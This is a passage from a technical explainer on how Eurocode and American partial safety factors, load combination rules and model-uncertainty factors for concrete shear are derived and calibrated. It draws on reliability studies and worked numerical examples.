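β = 3.8 × (0.8αR + 0.7αQ)

where αR and αQ are the true sensitivity factors. The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1, which leaves a little spare safety, and β reaches 4.04 in the best case. It stays at or above 3.8 as long as the load's standard deviation is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times the resistance's. (Köhler prints slightly wider limits, 0.956 for αR and 0.9 for αQ, where the formula gives 0.93 and 0.87.)

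Outside that range, the design falls short of the target reliability. β drops towards 3.04 if almost all the uncertainty is in the strength, and towards 2.66, or about 4 failures in 1,000, if almost all of it is in the load. A light steel roof under snow is close to the second case, because the strength of steel varies little and snow loads vary a lot. For a variable that dominates, designers can use a sensitivity factor of 1 instead. For a secondary variable, they use 40 percent of the usual value, which is 0.32 for strength and 0.28 for loads.

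The values of 0.8 and 0.7 also assume a 50-year period. The largest load in a single year is more variable than the largest in 50 years, so loads carry more weight in a one-year calculation. For a one-year period, the draft fib Model Code 2020, a guide by the international concrete federation, uses 0.7 for resistance and 0.8 for loads, according to *Probabilistic Models for Resistance Variables in fib Model Code 2020* (Sýkora, Botte and colleagues, 2022).

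### Where 1.15 for steel and 1.5 for concrete come from

The resistance of a concrete member is roughly the product of the material's strength, a dimension, and a correction for errors in the design formula. If all three are lognormal, the derivation of the partial factor is short.

1. The coefficient of variation of the resistance is V_R = √(V_f² + V_a² + V_θ²), for material strength, geometry and model error.
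2. The design resistance is the mean resistance times exp(−αRβV_R).
3. The characteristic strength, at the 5 percent fractile, is the mean strength times exp(−1.645V_f), since 5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean.
4. Dividing the resistance calculated from the characteristic strength by the design resistance gives the partial factor:

γ = exp(αRβV_R − 1.645V_f)

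The second term reduces the factor to account for the safety already in the characteristic strength. For reinforcing steel, engineers usually explain the factor with a V of 0.04 for strength, 0.05 for geometry and 0.025 for the model. V_R is then 0.069, and γ = exp(3.04 × 0.069 − 1.645 × 0.04) = 1.15. For concrete, they use 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 1.29. They multiply this by about 1.15 because concrete in a structure is usually weaker than concrete in test specimens. The result is 1.49, which is rounded to 1.5 in the code.

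The Model Code uses different inputs. Sýkora and colleagues also divide the factor by the average ratio of real to calculated resistance, and treat the difference between specimens and the structure as another source of scatter.

| | Steel, usual account | Steel, Model Code 2020 | Concrete, usual account | Concrete, Model Code 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V of material strength | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
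| V of geometry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| V of model error | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Specimens to structure | none | none | factor of 1.15 | V of 0.12, mean 0.95 |
| V_R | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| Partial factor | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The model error for steel has nearly doubled, but the factor has hardly moved. Beams in bending tests carried on average 9 percent more than the formula predicts, and this offsets the extra scatter. Bars also tend to end up closer to the compressed side of a slab than the drawings show, which takes back about 5 percent in a slab with an effective depth of 200 mm. (The effective depth is the distance from the compressed face to the bars.)

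*Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2023) says that the first Eurocode factors came mainly from past experience. Both accounts therefore explain numbers that already existed, and whoever chose the inputs presumably knew what answer to expect, so the matching results should not be read as confirmation of 1.15 and 1.5.

The newer inputs are more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. For concrete, inferring the strength in the structure from test specimens contributes 47 percent of the variance, while scatter among the specimens contributes 32 percent. For steel reinforcement, variation in the position of the bars contributes more than variation in the strength of the steel.

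### Where 1.35 and 1.5 for loads come from

Permanent loads, such as the weight of the structure, are roughly normally distributed, and their characteristic value is usually the mean. The partial factor is therefore 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V, or 1 + 2.66V. A factor of 1.35 corresponds to a V of 0.13, which has to cover both the weight and any error in calculating its effect on the member. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, put the calculation error at 0.10, which leaves about 0.085 for the weight. They assume 0.05 for concrete's own weight and usually 0.10 for partitions and other fixed items. With the calculation error included, these values give factors of 1.30 and 1.38, on either side of 1.35. The Model Code uses separate factors, 1.25 for self-weight and 1.35 for other permanent loads.

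For variable loads, engineers usually describe the largest load in a period by a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. Köhler's formula gives a design load of (1 + 3.87V) times the mean 50-year maximum. The characteristic wind or snow load is (1 − 0.46V) times that mean. It is below the mean because a load with a 2 percent chance of occurring in any one year has a 64 percent chance of occurring at least once in 50 years.

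With the scatter assumed by Köhler and colleagues, the ratio of design load to characteristic load is:

- 1.65 for wind (V = 0.14)
- 1.95 for snow (V = 0.20)
- 1.49 for imposed loads, the Eurocode name for live loads (V = 0.26)

Imposed loads vary the most but need the smallest factor, because their characteristic value is already 1.35 times the mean 50-year maximum. The Eurocode's single factor of 1.5 fits them well but is too low for wind and snow, even before adding the uncertainty in how wind presses on a particular building or snow settles on a particular roof.

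Even a rough split into partial factors keeps reliability much closer to its target than a single safety factor does. Köhler designed a beam that carries its own weight and a variable load at the middle, so the weight's share of the total load grows with the span. Köhler then looked for the best single factor and the best set of three, for strength, weight and variable load. Over a range of spans, the squared deviations of the reliability index β from its target totalled 1.88 with the single factor and 0.026 with the three.

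Several sets of partial factors can also be equally good. For a 6-metre span, factors of 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on weight and 1.44 on the variable load give the same beam as 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31. The difference between the Eurocode factor of 1.35 on permanent load and the American factor of 1.2 therefore means little by itself. A comparison has to include the whole set of factors and the characteristic values they apply to.

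### How reliable are Eurocode designs?

Several groups have tested the compromise by designing large numbers of members to the code and then calculating β for each. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, covered several materials, failure modes, variable loads and load shares, over one-year and 50-year periods. They recommend switching to the one-year period, lowering the factor on self-weight for materials whose weight varies little, and slightly raising the factors on wind and snow. None of this would require changes to the codes for individual materials.

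*Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) examined steel members in the Central European climate. It combined permanent load with snow, wind or imposed load, each at nine shares of the total. Designs made with the full factors of 1.35 and 1.5 had an average β of 3.6. An alternative rule in EN 1990, with a reduced factor on permanent load, gave 3.3. When the factors were recalibrated for a target of 3.8, the standard deviation of β was 0.39 with one factor for all variable loads and 0.13 with separate factors for snow, wind and imposed load.

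They also tried two refinements that made little difference. A heavier penalty on unsafe designs, which the American group had considered in 1980, changed the required strength by less than 5 percent when each load had its own factor. Letting the load factor rise with the variable load's share saved less than 4 percent.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen set up 810 cases in steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. The average reliability index, β, was 3.74 with the full factors, and 3.51 and 3.48 under the two alternative combination rules. Individual values under the full factors ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million. After recalibration with a separate factor for each load, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

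Formichi and colleagues examined the maps from which designers read their snow and wind loads, which the others had left out. In Germany, a statistical analysis of weather records gives snow loads that average 0.71 of the values on the map and wind pressures that average 0.83, so designers there add safety before they apply any factor. When they ignored this extra safety, Formichi and colleagues found an average β of 3.82 for six kinds of member. When they included it, with its variation from place to place, the average rose to 3.90.

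| Study | Average β, full factors | Recalibrated factors: permanent / imposed / wind / snow |
|---|---|---|
| Nadolski and colleagues, steel | 3.6 | 1.13 / 1.60 / 2.08 / 2.33 |
| Köhler and colleagues, 810 cases | 3.74 | 1.19 / 1.60 / 1.94 / 2.35 |
| Formichi and colleagues, map safety ignored | 3.82 | 1.10 / 1.56 / 2.14 / 2.52 |
| Formichi and colleagues, map safety included | 3.90 | 1.10 / 1.56 / 2.00 / 1.96 |

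Nadolski and colleagues also raised the factor on steel strength, to 1.22, so their load factors are not quite comparable with the rest. Still, in every row the factor on permanent load could be lower, the factor on imposed load is about right, and the factors on wind and snow are too low to meet the target.

The averages differ partly because the groups assumed different distributions. For reinforcing bars, Köhler and colleagues take the characteristic strength to be 93 percent of the mean. Formichi and colleagues use 85 percent, because Italian bars with a specified strength of 450 N/mm² averaged 528 N/mm² in tests. For imposed loads, the characteristic value is 1.35 times the mean 50-year maximum in one study and 1.67 times in the other. For wind, Nadolski and colleagues assume that the real coefficients average 0.8 times the Eurocode values, while Köhler and colleagues use 0.97 for the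 corresponding correction.

These choices can easily shift β by more than the averages differ. When Nadolski and colleagues varied their inputs within plausible limits, β for a given design moved by 1.1 on average between the best and worst case, far more than the difference between 3.6 and 3.8. They also calculated a β of only about 2.3 for steel structures designed under Belarusian rules, although these structures had an acceptable failure record. Either the structures were safer than calculated or a β of 2.3 is enough for them, and we cannot tell which from the failure record alone. The spread between designs within one study is better evidence, since the same assumptions apply to all of them.

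In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025), Formichi, Landi and Croce conclude that Eurocode designs meet the target once the maps are taken into account, and that higher factors would waste material. Their case is stronger for average reliability than for the spread around it, because snow and wind still need factors close to 2 in their own calculation. A safety margin that comes from a map is also easy to lose. If a country drew a more accurate snow map and kept the factor of 1.5, its new roofs would be less safe without anyone having decided to lower the standard.

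### The second generation keeps the old numbers

The revised safety code, EN 1990:2023, still recommends 1.35 and 1.50, though each country can set its own values. Formichi (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, quotes the JRC background report's description of these values as "a good and acceptable compromise". The report's optimised alternative was 1.20 for permanent load, 1.60 for imposed load, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, nearly the same as the set from Köhler and colleagues. The report's arguments against adopting this set are that the theory is open to question, existing structures have not performed badly, and the economic consequences could be large.

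The second argument is weak because failures are so rare, as in the American record. Köhler and colleagues accept that the record is good but object to the wasted material, which they see as a major obstacle to more sustainable building. If some designs reach 4.5 while others reach 2.4, the safer ones contain material that adds little.

EN 1990:2023 is more precise about loads that partly cancel. The weight of a beam's overhang, for instance, reduces the bending in its main span. Designers may treat the beam's whole weight as a single source and multiply all of it by 1.35, because if the concrete is heavier than expected in one place, it is probably heavier everywhere. A more cautious designer might multiply the harmful weight by 1.35 and the helpful weight by only 1.00. In one of Formichi's examples, the cautious method gives a design bending moment 6 percent higher, and in another, with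 a long overhang, 68 percent higher. Where the danger is overturning or uplift, designers still use separate factors, 1.35 for the harmful part and about 1.15 for the helpful part.

### Lower factors for lower variability

The new concrete code, EN 1992-1-1:2023, is more flexible about material factors than the earlier edition. Pérez Caldentey (2025), in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*, lists a rational method of modifying these factors among the code's key changes. The earlier edition already permitted some reductions, and the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors* explains that designers could use them to save steel and embodied carbon.

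*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (Feiri, Lux and colleagues, 2026) describes the new method, which is in Annex A of the code. The method uses the formula derived above, corrected for average bias, and a list of standard inputs. A designer who can show that an input is better than standard can use the better value and recalculate the factor. For a member with an effective depth of 200 mm and the Model Code's inputs, the steel factor falls from 1.15 to about 1.08 if the builder works to stricter tolerances, or to about 1.04 if someone measures the depth in the finished member.

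The concrete code also has a new factor of 1.4 for shear in members without shear reinforcement. Shear strength depends on roughly the cube root of the concrete's strength, so a given percentage scatter in concrete strength causes only about a third as much scatter in shear strength. Error in the shear formula contributes about 60 percent of the variance, so more consistent concrete would do little to lower the factor.

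Reductions of this kind can conflict with the fixed sensitivity factors. As the scatter in strength shrinks, the load dominates more, and the sensitivity factor of 0.7 for loads becomes too low. For a member that carries only an imposed load with a V of 0.26, measuring the depth cuts V_R from 0.081 to 0.064. If the designer then makes the member smaller to match, its β in the simple normal model falls from 3.92, just above the target, to 3.76, just below it.

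Feiri and colleagues found a larger discrepancy. They multiplied three normally distributed variables with a combined V of 0.199, just under the method's limit of 0.20, and assumed a partial factor of 1.60. The simplified method gave a β of 4.29, while a full simulation gave 3.57, a failure probability 20 times as high. In a second example, with a V of 0.10, the values were 4.98 and 4.56. Most of the gap arises because normal variables produce more very low strengths than the lognormal variables that the formula assumes. The error should be much smaller for materials whose strengths are close to lognormal. However, Annex A does not specify a distribution, and Feiri and colleagues recommend the method mainly for preliminary checks.

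### Credit for quality control

Under Annex A the designer still has to show that variability is lower. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, propose a way to calculate the reduction from the tests that manufacturers and builders carry out anyway. They treat testing as a filter. Before the tests, the mean and scatter of a batch of bricks are uncertain. Poor batches are more likely to fail, so the batches that pass are better and more alike. Given the chance that a batch of any particular quality will pass, Bayes' rule yields the distribution of accepted bricks and its lower V. With the usual 0.8 and 3.8, and a characteristic strength at the 5 percent fractile, the partial factor can then be divided by

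exp(1.4 × reduction in V)

They applied this to a masonry wall 3.3 metres high, for which the standard partial factor is 1.5. Two rounds of checks cut the V of brick strength from 0.25 to 0.18, of mortar strength from 0.27 to 0.20, and of the load's offset from centre, which depends on workmanship, from 0.47 to 0.34. The V of the wall's resistance fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and the factor fell to 1.40, or 1.38 under another estimate of the scatter. Almost all the benefit came from checking the bricks and the workmanship, because the wall's strength depends very little on the mortar.

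These reductions come from a simulation, and nobody has yet compared them with measurements from real brickworks and building sites. Inspection can make a large difference, as the American survey found for brick walls. But if the standard factor of 1.5 was based on masonry that had already passed similar tests, lowering it because of those tests would count their effect twice.

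## Combining imposed, wind and snow loads

So far each partial factor has covered one variable load, but most buildings carry several. In an office building, for example, the characteristic imposed load (people and furniture) might cause a load effect of 100 in a column of the frame, and the characteristic wind load might cause 60. With the Eurocode factor of 1.5 on both, the total is 1.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 240. A designer who used that total would be assuming that the floors are fullest during the worst storm. This will almost certainly never happen, so some of the column's material would be wasted. The difficulty is deciding how much of one load to expect while another is at its peak.

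### Peak loads and ordinary loads

The National Bureau of Standards used two values for each variable load. The lifetime maximum is the largest load in 50 years, and the arbitrary-point-in-time value is the load on a random day. Surveys of offices found an average imposed load of about 12 pounds per square foot, while the American standard set the design load at 50. In the Bureau's distribution for wind, the average load on a random day is about 1 percent of the design load. On a random day, then, the column carries an average of about 24 of its 100 units of imposed load and less than 1 of its 60 units of wind load.

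Loads also differ in how long they last. Furniture stays for years and changes when a new tenant moves in, while a gale passes in hours. Imposed load has both lasting and brief parts, and it is usually heaviest when a short event, such as a crowd or a refurbishment, adds to the weight of the furniture.

### Three quarters of everything

The one-third increase in allowable stress in the older American codes amounts to designing for three quarters of the total load. It made members that carry mostly wind load less reliable, and it could cancel out the wind load.

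Suppose the column carries an effect of 100 from the dead load (the building's own weight), 100 from the imposed load and 60 from the wind. These total 260, which the rule reduces by a quarter to 195. But the dead and imposed loads alone come to 200, so the designer could ignore the wind and get the same column. This happens whenever the wind effect is less than a third of the other loads' combined effect. The rule goes wrong because it also reduces the dead load, which is always present.

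Canada's building code left the dead load unreduced and multiplied the sum of the variable loads by 0.7 if there were two and by 0.6 if there were three. The National Bureau of Standards objected with the example of an interior column in a symmetrical frame, where the floor loads compress the column and the wind bends it. Under the Canadian rule, the designer would allow for only 70 percent of the bending from wind, even though fully loaded floors do not reduce the force of the wind.

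### Turkstra's rule

In 1972 C. J. Turkstra of the University of Waterloo proposed a rule for combining loads. It assumes that the largest total occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their ordinary values. Each variable load needs its own check, so two loads need two checks. If the floor load has a maximum of 100 and an ordinary value of 24, and the wind load has a maximum of 60 and an ordinary value of 1, the column has to carry 100 + 1 = 101 with the floors full, or 60 + 24 = 84 in the worst storm.

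The American load factors of 1980 follow this rule, so they combine the full wind load with only half the live load. When the full live load was combined with ordinary wind, the calculated wind factor was only 0.10, and the four researchers dropped it. They chose the rule partly for its simplicity and partly because failures often happen when a single load becomes extreme.

Turkstra's rule can be unsafe when two loads are both high but neither is at its maximum. Suppose that during a refurbishment the imposed load reaches 75 while a moderate gale adds 45. The total is 120, well above the totals of 101 and 84 used in the rule. The total when one load peaks can't exceed the largest total overall, so the rule can underestimate the maximum but never overestimate it. The lowest reliability index (β) from these checks is therefore, strictly, an upper bound on the member's reliability, although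 the National Bureau of Standards described it as a lower bound.

The rule is also unsafe when a peak lasts a long time. If the imposed load is at its maximum because a tenant has filled the floors with filing cabinets, it will stay there for years, and the structure must resist it together with the strongest wind in all those years.

### Loads as pulses

J. Ferry Borges and M. Castanheta, working in Lisbon, had published a model that deals with duration. It divides the building's life into equal intervals for each load. The load stays constant within an interval and takes a new, independent value in the next. Imposed load might change every five years and wind every year. The calculation starts with the load that changes fastest:

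1. Find the distribution of the largest wind load within one five-year interval of imposed load.
2. Add it to the imposed load in that interval.
3. Find the largest of these sums over the ten intervals in 50 years.

If a load is present in an interval with probability p, and F(x) is the chance that it is no greater than x when it is present, then the chance that its maximum over r intervals is no greater than x is

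[1 − p(1 − F(x))]ʳ

If a wind load has a 2 percent chance of exceeding its characteristic value in any one year, the chance that it will do so at least once during a five-year tenancy is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. The chance that it is above that value at an arbitrary moment is close to zero.

The National Bureau of Standards considered this model and rejected it for practical work. Load surveys seldom reveal how long the intervals are or how often a load is absent, and the results are sensitive to both.

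Load-coincidence methods, such as the one that Y. K. Wen published in 1977, start from how often each load occurs and how long it lasts. If two loads occur at random ν₁ and ν₂ times a year, and last d₁ and d₂ years each time, they coincide about

ν₁ν₂(d₁ + d₂)

times a year. Suppose a crowd fills the floors once a year for 6 hours and there are two gales a year of 10 hours each. The two will coincide about once in 270 years. If the floors instead hold heavy stock for three months every year, they will coincide with a gale about every second year. The engineer then adds up the chances that either load alone, or the two together, will exceed the column's strength. According to the Bureau, research on how often a combined load rises past a given level showed that Turkstra's rule was a good approximation in many practical cases.

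Two loads that act at the same time may still peak at different moments. Chou, Mensing and colleagues (1980), in *Seismic Safety Margins Research Program Load Combination Project*, considered pipes in nuclear plants, where an earthquake and the discharge of a relief valve each shake the pipe for a short time. Many designers combined the peak effects of such vibrations by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For effects of 100 and 60, this gives 117, while adding them gives 160. Chou and colleagues warned that in a severe earthquake the real response has a significant chance of exceeding the square-root value.

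### The Eurocode's ψ factors

Eurocode designers also let each variable load take its turn as the leading load, but they multiply the others by a combination factor, ψ0. There are two more factors for other purposes. NSAI's *prEN 1990* (2020), the draft of the revised safety code that Ireland's standards authority circulated for comment, defines the three values as follows:

- The combination value, ψ0 times the characteristic load, accompanies a leading load in strength checks.
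- The frequent value, ψ1 times the characteristic load, is a level that the load on a building exceeds 1 percent of the time. Designers use it for temporary problems such as vibration, and for some checks on accidents.
- The quasi-permanent value, ψ2 times the characteristic load, is a level that a floor load exceeds half the time. Designers use it for slow effects such as the gradual sagging of concrete, and alongside earthquakes.

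| Load | ψ0 | ψ1 | ψ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes and offices | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shops | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Storage | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Snow, up to 1,000 m altitude | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Snow, higher sites and most Nordic countries | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the column, the designer makes two checks:

- imposed load leading: 1.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 60 = 204
- wind leading: 1.5 × 60 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 195

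The larger figure, 204, governs and is 15 percent below the plain sum of 240. If snow on the roof added a characteristic effect of 40 at a low-lying site, the plain sum would be 300 and the governing combination 234, with the imposed load still leading. In a warehouse, ψ0 for the imposed load is 1.0, so even without snow, the check with wind leading brings the total back to 240. This is reasonable because a full warehouse may stay full all winter.

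The draft code also has a formula for estimating ψ0, based on the pulse model. For wind that accompanies an imposed load, the formula divides a fairly high value of the strongest wind in one tenancy by the design value of the strongest wind in the whole period. With a 50-year period, a target β of 3.8, a new tenant every five years and a coefficient of variation of 0.14 for the 50-year wind load, ψ0 is 0.56, close to the table's 0.6. It would be 0.44 with a new tenant every year and 0.61 with one every ten years, so the Bureau's complaint about sensitivity was fair. For an imposed load that accompanies wind, with a coefficient of variation of 0.26, the same calculation gives only 0.37, which makes the table's 0.7 much more conservative.

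The American rules reduce the combined load by more than the Eurocode does. With the 1980 factors, the plain sum for the column would be 1.6 × 100 + 1.3 × 60 = 238, but the governing combination is 160, about a third less. The two codes define their loads differently, so the totals of 160 and 204 are not directly comparable, but the percentage reductions are. The American reduction suits a floor whose peak load is a crowd that leaves the same day, while the Eurocode reduction suits one that stays heavily loaded for years, and most offices are probably in between.

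### Expressions 6.10, 6.10a and 6.10b

The same idea can apply to the building's own weight. This hardly changes over time, but it may be greater than the drawings imply, and the same building is unlikely to also get an extreme imposed load. EN 1990 therefore lets the designer either use expression 6.10, which applies the full factor of 1.35 to the permanent load together with the full leading variable load, or calculate expressions 6.10a and 6.10b and use the larger result. Expression 6.10a keeps the 1.35 on the permanent load but multiplies every variable load by its ψ0. Expression 6.10b keeps the leading variable load at full value and multiplies the permanent load by 0.85 × 1.35, or about 1.15.

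For the column, the totals depend on how heavy the building is:

| Permanent load effect | 6.10 | 6.10a | 6.10b | Reduction from using the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 339 | 294 | 319 | 6% |
| 222 | 504 | 459 | 459 | 9% |
| 400 | 744 | 699 | 663 | 6% |

In *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis* (TU Dresden, 2019), Salehi found a similar maximum for a concrete beam, which needed up to about 9 percent more steel under 6.10. Salehi considered the extra steel wasteful, since most of the beams were already safer than the target.

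Croce, Formichi and Landi (2022), in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, looked at which load combinations 24 countries use. Thirteen use 6.10, five use the pair 6.10a and 6.10b, and five let the designer decide. The remaining country uses the pair but leaves variable loads out of 6.10a. For members under permanent and imposed load, Croce and colleagues found that designs to 6.10 commonly reach the target β of 3.8. Designs to the pair can fall below it, especially where the material's strength varies a lot, as in concrete columns without special quality control. Leaving variable loads out of 6.10a lowered β considerably in heavy buildings, and Croce and colleagues saw no argument for doing so except cost.

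Salehi ran 4,455 reliability analyses covering five materials and imposed, wind and snow loads. The average β was 4.29 under Expression 6.10 and 4.10 under the pair. Köhler and colleagues found a similar drop.

The usual argument for the pair is that it makes reliability more even. Salehi found that under 6.10 heavy buildings are safer than they need to be and light ones less safe, so it makes sense to reduce the strength required of the heavy ones. Croce and colleagues found nearly constant reliability under 6.10 in some of their cases, and lower reliability in heavy buildings under the pair. The disagreement comes partly from the range of buildings studied. Croce and colleagues included only imposed loads, up to two thirds of the total, while Salehi also included very light structures, where snow and wind lower β. Even in Salehi's results, the pair only reduces the standard deviation of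 β from 0.70 to 0.68, because most of the spread comes from differences between materials and between types of load.

Croce and colleagues also argue that a heavy building needs its full reliability all the time, while a light one needs it only on the rare occasions when it is heavily loaded. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because a building that has carried its own weight for a year has already passed its main test. Unless it deteriorates, another year under the same weight adds little risk.

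In Salehi's steel members, β rose when a second variable load was added to the first, which suggests that the ψ0 values are at least large enough. However, Salehi combined the loads by Turkstra's rule, which tends to overstate reliability in these cases.

### Loads that oppose each other

Adding the peak effects of all loads may be wasteful, but it is safe when the loads act in the same direction. When one load counteracts another, a larger factor on the helpful load makes the design less safe.

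In the wall from the first section, the weight causes 400 psi of compression, the wind causes 500 psi of tension, and the material can resist 200 psi of tension. If the designer multiplied the weight by the usual 1.2 and the wind by 1.3, the net tension would be 650 − 480 = 170 psi, and the wall would pass. With a factor of 0.9 on the weight instead, the net tension is 650 − 360 = 290 psi, and the wall fails. Even without a resistance factor, the wall would have to be a quarter heavier to pass.

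The net load is so unreliable because its average is the difference between the wind and weight averages, while its variance is the sum of their variances. Suppose the weight averages 400 with a coefficient of variation of 0.10, and the wind averages 500 with a coefficient of variation of 0.37. Their standard deviations are 40 and 185, so the net tension has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 189.

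The National Bureau of Standards chose the factor of 0.9 by symmetry. On average, dead load is 1.05 times the calculated value. The ordinary factor of 1.2 is 0.15 above that average, so the factor for dead load that helps resist the wind was set 0.15 below it. The four researchers then calculated the matching wind factor for a target β of only 2.0, because existing designs were weaker when loads opposed each other. They found values of 1.22 to 1.26 for steel beams and used 1.3 to match the other combinations. Reaching 2.5, the target for wind and gravity acting together, would have required a factor of 1.5. A wall that depends on its weight to resist the wind was therefore allowed a higher chance of failure than a beam that carries wind and gravity loads together.

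The Ferrybridge cooling towers worked in much the same way as this wall. They were tall, thin concrete shells that relied on their own weight to keep the windward side in compression, and three of them collapsed in a gale in 1965. The Bureau links the collapse to opposing loads, citing a paper by D. E. Allen on safety factors for stress reversal.

Eurocode designers leave out any variable load that would help the structure. For example, the weight of furniture may help hold a building down against the wind, but the building could be empty when a storm comes.

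### Storms that bring wind and snow

Nearly all these methods treat the loads as independent, which NSAI lists as an assumption behind the ψ0 formula. Some dependence is harmless or even helpful. For example, there is no snow on the hottest day of the year, so designers need not combine extreme heat with snow. An error in the structural analysis can raise the effects of all loads together, but the National Bureau of Standards found this effect small enough to ignore compared with the scatter in the loads.

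Combined loads are more serious when one event causes both. In nuclear plants, the concern was that an earthquake could break a large coolant pipe, so that the plant would have to withstand both at once. Chou and colleagues thought this extremely unlikely but still considered it prudent to design for the combination, provided that this did not make normal operation riskier.

A blizzard is a much more common example. Suppose that heavy snow and a severe wind each have a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year. If they are independent, both will occur in the same year about once in 2,500 years, and on the same day far less often. But if a quarter of heavy snowfalls come with a severe wind, they will occur together about once in 200 years. Wen's method, which multiplies the separate frequencies, would then give a coincidence rate that is far too low.

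The effect on a particular roof is harder to predict, because wind also moves snow. It can blow some snow off an exposed roof and pile the rest against a parapet or a taller adjacent building, so the total load falls while one part of the roof carries much more. A single ψ0 of 0.5 or 0.6 can't represent both effects. Countries may set their own values, and a country with frequent blizzards would have good reason to use higher values for wind and snow together.

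## Errors in the design formula: shear in concrete beams

The load combinations above assume that an engineer who knows the loads and the strength of the concrete can predict whether a beam will hold. This is nearly true for bending, but shear, which breaks a beam along a diagonal crack, is much harder to predict unless the beam has steel across the crack. In many codes, the formula for shear strength is a curve fitted to laboratory tests, so these codes also need an allowance for error in the formula.

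### Measured strength over predicted strength

Researchers describe the error in a formula with a variable called model uncertainty, θ:

θ = measured strength / predicted strength

Researchers load beams until they break, then calculate the strength the formula predicts from each beam's measured dimensions and concrete strength, leaving out all safety factors. The ratio of measured to predicted strength is θ, so a θ of 1.2 means that the beam carried 20 percent more than predicted. The mean of θ over many tests is the formula's bias, and its coefficient of variation (V) measures the scatter. Multiplying the formula by a constant easily corrects the bias, but scatter needs a safety factor.

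If θ is lognormal, the reasoning behind the Eurocode material factors gives a partial factor for model error alone:

γ_Rd = exp(α_R β V_θ) / mean θ

With the usual sensitivity factor α_R of 0.8 and a target β of 3.8, an unbiased formula needs a γ_Rd of 1.16 if V is 0.05 and 1.84 if V is 0.20. Engineers use a smaller α_R where model error is only a secondary source of uncertainty.

Eurocode designers rarely see γ_Rd, because the published material factor is usually the product of γ_Rd and a factor for the material itself. On the load side, γ_Sd is usually part of the load factor. It covers errors in calculating the effect of a load, such as the shear force that a known weight causes at the end of a beam. Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, assumed a V of 0.10 for this error, which gives a γ_Sd of about 1.11 if the error is treated as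 a secondary variable. When they left the error out of their calibration for concrete shear, the factor required on strength fell from 1.53 to 1.42, so leaving it out is unsafe. They found that some earlier studies had left it out, and that others didn't make clear which errors they had counted.

### Material, fabrication and professional error

The American researchers of 1980 called the same ratio the professional term. They described strength by multiplying this ratio by two others, a material term for material properties and a fabrication term for dimensions. For the compact steel beam, the professional term supplied 22 percent of the variance. Suppose a concrete beam in shear has a V of 0.06 for material, 0.05 for fabrication and 0.15 for the professional term. The total is √(0.0036 + 0.0025 + 0.0225), or about 0.17, and the professional term supplies 79 percent of the variance. Halving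 the scatter in the material would reduce the total only to 0.16, while halving the formula's error would reduce it to 0.11.

The scatter in the professional term varies a good deal even within steel design. Galambos put it at zero for a bar in tension, whose strength is its area times its yield stress. For plate girders, which are deep beams made from welded plates, the figures were 0.05 in bending and 0.11 in shear.

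### Why shear is harder than bending

When a concrete beam bends, it cracks along the bottom and the steel bars there carry the tension. Its bending strength depends mainly on the force at which the bars yield and their distance from the compressed concrete at the top. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear behaviour of thick slabs*, observe that the major codes predict almost identical bending strengths, but their predictions of shear strength for the same thick slab can differ by a factor of three.

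Many beams contain stirrups, steel bars that cross the diagonal cracks and hold them together. Builders usually leave them out of floor slabs and thick foundations to save work. Without stirrups, the concrete and the long bars must resist the shear. The rough faces of the crack lock together, the long bars act as dowels, the uncracked concrete above carries some of the force, and narrow cracks still transmit a little tension. *Shear failure in reinforced concrete members without transverse reinforcement* (Barros, Beck and Bittencout, 2021) explains that researchers agree on these mechanisms but not on which matter most.

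The first edition of Eurocode 2, the European concrete code, uses a fitted curve:

shear strength = 0.18 × k × (100ρf)^(1/3) × width × depth

Here f is the concrete's compressive strength in megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre), and ρ is the area of the long steel bars as a share of the cross-section. The factor k is 1 + √(200/depth), capped at 2, with the depth in millimetres, so the formula gives deep beams less strength per unit of area. The units on the two sides do not match, as is common with fitted curves. The designer divides the result by 1.5, the usual partial safety factor for concrete.

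The fib Model Code 2010, an earlier edition of the international guide mentioned above, has an alternative formula that includes more of the physics. It accounts for how much the beam stretches and how large the stones in the concrete are, because these affect the width and roughness of the cracks.

### How far the formulas miss

Slobbe and colleagues compared both formulas with 744 tests from a database compiled by American and German concrete committees. Barros and colleagues checked the Brazilian code against 751 tests, nearly all from a later version of the same database.

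| Formula | Mean θ | V of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurocode 2, shear without stirrups | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Model Code 2010, shear without stirrups | 1.34 | 0.19 |
| Brazilian code, shear without stirrups | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| Steel plate girder, shear | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Compact steel beam, bending | 1.02 | 0.06 |

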